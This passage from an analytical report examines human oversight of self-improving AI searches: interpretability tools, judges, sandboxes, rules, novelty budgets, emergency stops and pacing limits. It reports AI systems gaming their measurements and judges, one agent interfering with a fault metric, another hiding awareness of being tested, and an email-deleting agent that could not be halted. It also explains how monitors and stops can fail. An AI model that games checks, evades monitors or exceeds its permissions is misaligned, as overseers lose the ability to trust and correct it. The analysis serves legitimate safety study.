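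*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of the model together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. More accurate reconstructions receive a higher reward, so the description has to contain real information about the numbers.

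Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents that used the descriptions were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a description could sound plausible and still mislead a reviewer. Because the translators start as copies of the model they describe, a search that kept changing its underlying model would probably need to keep training new translators. The method also has to put everything into human language, which may have no words for a concept the search has just invented.

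Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly, because written reasoning may become less informative. For now, a worrying description is a good reason to investigate an artifact, but people need more than a reassuring description to approve it.

### Better labels or a different method

Critiques and debates change what the judge knows before giving a verdict, and the verdict can still be used as a label or reward in preference-based training. Better labels are valuable, but a system trained on the verdicts still has an incentive to win the judge's approval by any means that works, as the impersonated judges show.

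The model still had this incentive when Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to choose between two solutions, as in ordinary preference-based training. It learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it submitted one solution at a time. The critic helped because it gave the judge reasons to reject a wrong solution.

Recursive reward modeling repeats preference-based training with better-equipped judges, so the limits of preference models apply at every stage. Weak-to-strong training does not have to use comparisons, since its labels can be just "safe" or "unsafe". But the stronger model still learns from a fallible judge, and nothing in the method ensures that it won't learn the judge's systematic errors.

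Failure searches and interpretability depend less on preferences. A prompt that makes an agent delete a user's files is evidence about the agent whether or not anyone likes its other answers, and a reviewer can confirm it by running the prompt again. These methods keep this advantage only if their results aren't used to select agents. If the algorithm favoured agents whose internal activity looked harmless, it could produce agents that look harmless in interpretability tests but aren't. Developers would therefore need to reserve some tests for checking the agents it produces, and never use those tests to choose parents.

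## Rules, limits and stops set by people

People can also oversee a search without comparing its artifacts. They can decide beforehand what it rewards and where it may act, forbid certain actions, limit how fast its artifacts change, or stop it. None of these methods needs a ranking that a preference model could learn from, so the argument that steering is preference-based training does not seem to apply to them. But each works only if somebody recognises in time what to reward, restrict or stop.

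| Measure | What a person must recognise | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and environments | Which behaviour the reward will encourage | Before the run |
| Sandbox | Every route by which an artifact could affect the outside world | Before the run |
| Fixed rule | Which actions are always unacceptable | Before the run |
| Novelty or complexity budget | How much change reviewers can follow | Before the run, and again as the artifacts change |
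| Veto | That a particular artifact is dangerous | Before the search builds on it |
| Emergency stop | That the run as a whole is going wrong | Before the harm is irreversible |

### Designing the rewards and environments

Richard Socher, co-founder and chief executive of Recursive, defended this kind of control at a conference in December 2026. Lichtenberg reports three reasons Socher thinks fear of self-improving AI is overblown. Two are about controlling the AI, and the third is about proposals to slow its development.

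Socher argues that self-improving AI needs computing power, just as a factory where robots built more robots would still need supplies. He sees self-improvement as a matter of degree, and complains that in doomsday stories only the attackers are creative. He says people also set the terms, because "we define the rewards, we define the environments" in which the AI improves. He hopes Flint, the coding model Recursive released openly, will dispel some fears because people can see it for themselves.

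His second reason is the market. If a company spent billions on an AI that turned out to be fundamentally misaligned, it would turn the AI off.

Socher gives examples of how rewards go wrong. If a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, the quickest way is to build a million bots that call the service line and rate it five out of five. If 1,000 real customers gave an average of 3.8, the bots would raise the average to 4.999. When the instructions require real customers, the AI gives a $1,000 gift certificate for every call to get the top rating. Socher also concedes that an AI rewarded for hacking will get better at hacking, which he calls a major issue.

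A designer who writes the reward directly avoids the errors of a preference model, but the reward is still a proxy and can be over-optimized. Both faults in the example are easy to recognise because a million calls or a pile of gift certificates would show up in the company's records. Disconnecting unhappy customers before they reached the survey would be less obvious, because the score would rise and the records might look normal.

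Socher's claim also depends on how much of the environment people define. It is much stronger for systems like POET, where people chose the types of obstacle and the scoring, than for systems like OMNI-EPIC, where a language model wrote each environment and its reward, so somebody would have had to judge the rewards too. Even a well-designed reward doesn't determine the drives that agents acquire for themselves.

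Whoever provides the computing power for an open-ended search can withdraw it, which is a real means of control. But a search running in a data centre already has the supplies it needs, and the provider would have to see a reason to cut it off.

The market argument depends on the company noticing the misalignment, losing more from it than the AI earns, and having a switch that works. Lichtenberg points out that Socher assumes the switch works. The incentive is strong when the company pays for the fault, as with the gift certificates, but weaker when other people pay. Suppose an AI earns its owner $2 billion a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. But if the owner is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion a year and the AI remains profitable.

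An AI that successfully misled its customers might never look misaligned to the company. Open release also makes an AI harder to shut down. Nothing suggests that Flint is dangerous, but if it were, Recursive could not switch off the copies on other people's laptops.

### Sandboxes and fixed rules

A sandbox is a computing environment that keeps a program from reaching anything outside it. Sheth and colleagues suggest using sandboxes and limiting what a system can do in the real world while oversight methods mature. The people who build a sandbox need to understand its restrictions but not the artifacts inside. For example, an agent with no network connection can't send an email, even if its code is too strange for them to understand.

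People who design a sandbox have to anticipate every way out, including through people who read an agent's output and act on it. The protection also ends when someone takes an artifact out to use it. This must eventually happen, since a drug design, for example, can't help patients while it stays in the sandbox. Deciding what may leave requires judging the artifact, so the limits on evaluation apply here too.

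Fixed rules stay in force throughout a run. Sheth and colleagues accept that such rules can't cover every unsafe behaviour, but think such rules can prevent certain classes of failure. A program can enforce a precise rule without a model of human preferences, for instance by blocking any attempt to write outside one folder.

Sheth and colleagues also propose using a language model to assess whether each artifact complies with broad principles. This is much closer to preference-based training because the model's assessment is used in place of a person's judgment. However, the model gives only a pass or a fail, and the search can exploit its mistakes.

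Suppose one artifact in 1,000 violates a principle and the model misses 5 percent of these violations. About one artifact in 20,000 violates the principle and passes. But if the violation is useful, these artifacts might leave 1.5 times as many descendants as the others. If the descendants inherit the violation and the model keeps missing it, they will outnumber all the others after about 25 generations.

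Another proposal is to keep the search within a distance ε of behaviours that people know to be safe, as some reinforcement-learning methods do. The distance must be measured so that behaviours a small distance apart never differ greatly in harm. The search will probably run out of new behaviours to find if the set of safe ones never grows. But if every approved artifact joins the set, the search can move far from where it began in small steps. With ε = 0.1, a hundred approvals could take it a distance of 10, and its safety would depend on every one of them.

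### Budgets on novelty and complexity

A novelty or complexity budget limits how much an artifact may differ from the one before it, or how much more complex it may be. Sheth and colleagues hope such budgets would keep artifacts simple enough to review and stop small failures from compounding. A budget avoids preference-based training because people don't have to judge which artifacts are better.

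Even when each step is limited, the total change can become large. A program allowed to grow by 5 percent per generation can go from 1,000 lines to about 131,500 in a hundred generations. Developers could also cap the total length, but this would restrict what the search can eventually produce.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its danger. Storing the answer to a permission check may take only a few lines of code, but it made programs unsafe once the permission rules changed. An agent could also stay within a limit on the length of its own code by calling a large external library.

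Developers could instead pause the search whenever reviewers' errors in predicting the next artifact rise above a set level. This would address the problem more directly than a budget based on counting lines, but the search could go no faster than people learn.

### Whether speed, novelty and safety conflict

Sheth and colleagues argue that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety together, because the conflict comes from the nature of open-ended exploration. A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows when this would be true. Suppose safety depends entirely on human review. The share of artifacts that people review is

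s = H / (v × n)

where H is the number of hours that reviewers work each day, v is the number of artifacts per day and n is the time each review takes. With 200 hours of work, 1,000 artifacts and half an hour per review, people can review 40 percent. If the search doubles its speed, the share falls to 20 percent. If the artifacts also become so unfamiliar that each review takes twice as long, it falls to 10.

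The conflict eases if developers can hire more reviewers or make reviews quicker. A proof checker, for example, removes most of the human work of reviewing proofs. Some changes also make a system safer without making it noticeably slower or less inventive. The OpenClaw agent would have been safer if its instruction to ask for confirmation had been stored where its software couldn't delete it. The trade-off therefore applies mainly to systems whose developers have already made such changes. Sheth and colleagues' stronger claim, that improving any two of the three must make the third worse, goes too far.

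Their practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. They would let developers choose the balance according to how much harm a failure would do. Art and games leave room for a lot of exploration, drug discovery may need to go more slowly, and a self-driving car has to be fast and reliable, which leaves less room for novelty. They warn that research projects may favour speed or novelty by default if nobody makes this choice explicitly. The advice is hardest to apply to general-purpose agents, because the same agent might design both games and drugs.

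### Vetoes and emergency stops

A person can veto an artifact by removing it or by preventing the search from building on it. Vetoes require a person to judge artifacts, so they share the limits of selection by hand, although a person who vetoes only dangerous artifacts answers a narrower question than one who picks the best.

An emergency stop comes closer to avoiding those limits, because a halted search selects nothing. But developers usually start again. If they stop 20 runs that worry them and let the 21st continue, they have selected a run because it didn't worry them, which may mean that it is safe or that its faults are harder to see.

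People also have to stop a search in time. A search that produces 10,000 artifacts a day will produce about 200 more if a person needs half an hour to notice a problem and react, and about 3,300 more if no one reacts during an eight-hour night.

An automatic stop can react immediately when an artifact does something that people specified in advance, such as trying to reach the internet. But if one harmless artifact in 10,000 triggers the stop, the same search will halt about once a day, and its developers will be tempted to loosen the condition. A condition chosen in advance also can't cover a danger that nobody thought of.

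Human oversight requires a way to stop a program as well as notice a problem. An OpenClaw user could see that the agent was deleting emails but could not halt it remotely. A dependable stop should cut off the agent's computing power or its access to other systems, without relying on the agent to remember and obey an instruction. Stopping the agent still won't restore emails it has already deleted.

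### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, used several of these measures. It improved on more than one benchmark, including one that covers several programming languages, where the best score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

Its developers, Zhang, Hu and colleagues, ran the agents and their modifications in sandboxes, with a time limit on each execution. They restricted the process to improving the agents' own code for coding benchmarks. They monitored performance and changes to the code, and the archive recorded each agent's ancestry. People set the reward and the boundaries, but they did not choose which agents became parents.

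Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that one agent scored well on a measure of a fault by interfering with the measurement instead of removing the fault. The sandbox and the time limit could not prevent this because the agent stayed within both. The record of changes was more useful because it let people look at what the agent had done, and a programmer could recognise the trick in the code. It would have given much less protection if no programmer could follow it.

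Successors such as *Hyperagents* (2026), which can change its own procedure for making modifications, leave fewer parts of the system that agents cannot edit. Once agents can edit a part, people no longer control it simply by having written it. If this trend continues, it becomes more important to keep the sandbox, the stop mechanism and the activity records where no agent can change them.

A fixed rule can still be a bad one. In the permission experiments, some searches kept an unsafe program because a fixed rule relied on old scores. People have to be able to change the rules during a run and to recognise when they should.

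### How much people still steer in practice

The large AI companies are handing over more of their development work to AI, though they do not develop their models mainly through open-ended search. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that Google's AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

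That figure measures involvement rather than oversight, since a person who corrects one line of a change may not have checked the rest. It also weights every change equally, although one unsupervised change to a safety monitor could matter more than a thousand changes elsewhere.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people may still be steering most of that work. But *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it. People can still see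 the agents' reasoning, and Kavukcuoglu says full recursive self-improvement is still far away.

Other companies use different measures. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). This meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help but failed 75 percent of one kind of complex coding task, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI described people as still central to AI development. These figures can't be compared directly with the 88 percent, so they don't show which company keeps people most involved.

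People often seem to be involved because the AI can't yet manage without them. This kind of involvement will shrink as AI improves unless the companies decide to keep it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI but has not reached full self-improvement. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that the process speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He thinks full autonomy is probably the worst idea in human history.

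Outsiders have few ways to check how much control people keep. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) described an October report as a rare look at the companies' work towards self-improving AI. In November, the research organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on unusually deep access to the company. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That reason is understandable, but the redactions mean that the public has to take much of the assessment on trust.

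### Limits on the pace of development

Some proposals would limit how capable AI may become before its developers have shown that they can control it. This is called pacing, and it restricts the level or rate of progress but not the choice of artifacts. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

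Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the second and so on for N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the correct token (often part of a word) a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower numbers are better. Companies can calculate perplexity without anyone judging the model's answers, but someone would still have to decide which perplexity means a model is too far beyond human ability.

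In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its text prediction.

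Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine support Kaplan's first objection. Its best score on one benchmark more than doubled while the language model inside its agents stayed the same. The model's perplexity therefore did not change, and a limit on perplexity would not have detected the improvement. For open-ended search, companies would need to measure what the whole system can do, including the tools and code its agents have built.

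The rate of progress is also difficult to measure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when overall progress is, or seems likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it might imminently meet this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

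Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate as roughly twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. The range includes values well below and well above the threshold, so even with deep access, experts could not say with confidence which side the company was on. A limit that people set in advance gives weak protection if they can't tell when they have reached it.

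Socher's third reason for not fearing self-improving AI is that slowing down wouldn't work. By Lichtenberg's account, he told the conference that a pause everybody joined would help the companies already ahead, and that other countries wouldn't slow down until they were leading. He thinks a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance.

Pacing does benefit the leading company if every company slows by the same amount, because the leader then stays ahead. Under a common limit on AI ability, however, the leader would reach the limit first and the others would catch up. The worry about other countries is more serious, since a limit binds only those who accept it and let others check that they comply. This suggests that pacing would be hard to achieve, but it is no reason to think self-improving AI would be safe without it.

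A company that wanted to go past a limit would also have to convince somebody that its safeguards were adequate. For an open-ended system, this would mean showing that the sandboxes, rules and stops would work on artifacts that didn't exist yet. Pacing could give people time to work on that problem, but it doesn't solve it.

### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person in the loop is not enough by itself.

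Overseers need enough understanding to recognise when they should intervene, and enough control to make the intervention work. The OpenClaw user recognised the need to act but lacked the control to do so effectively. Someone watching an open-ended search might have a perfect emergency switch but not know when to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

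Oversight also requires an organisation to appoint particular people, train them, and give them time, suitable tools and clear responsibilities. A researcher who glances at the logs between other tasks would not meet this standard, even with permission to stop the run.

Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight, because some problems take longer to become visible than others. Real-time overseers correct or halt individual outputs. Systemic overseers look at results over days or weeks and can redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. In an open-ended search, a real-time overseer might veto an agent, a systemic overseer might notice that safety was declining over many generations and change the reward, and a compliance overseer might forbid the company to restart the run.

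This division of work would have helped with the self-modifying agent that became less reliable as it accumulated rules, because someone watching the overall trend could have noticed the decline.

The three layers are harder to keep apart when the system changes quickly. Gaube and colleagues designed their framework for AI that performs a specific task, such as finding bleeding in a brain scan, where a senior radiologist knows what a mistake looks like. An open-ended search has no fixed task, and it may pass through hundreds of generations in the days or weeks that systemic overseers need to see a pattern. Developers could slow the search enough for those overseers to keep up, or rely more on sandboxes and automatic stops. These work without anyone understanding the artifacts, but they cover only the dangers people foresaw.
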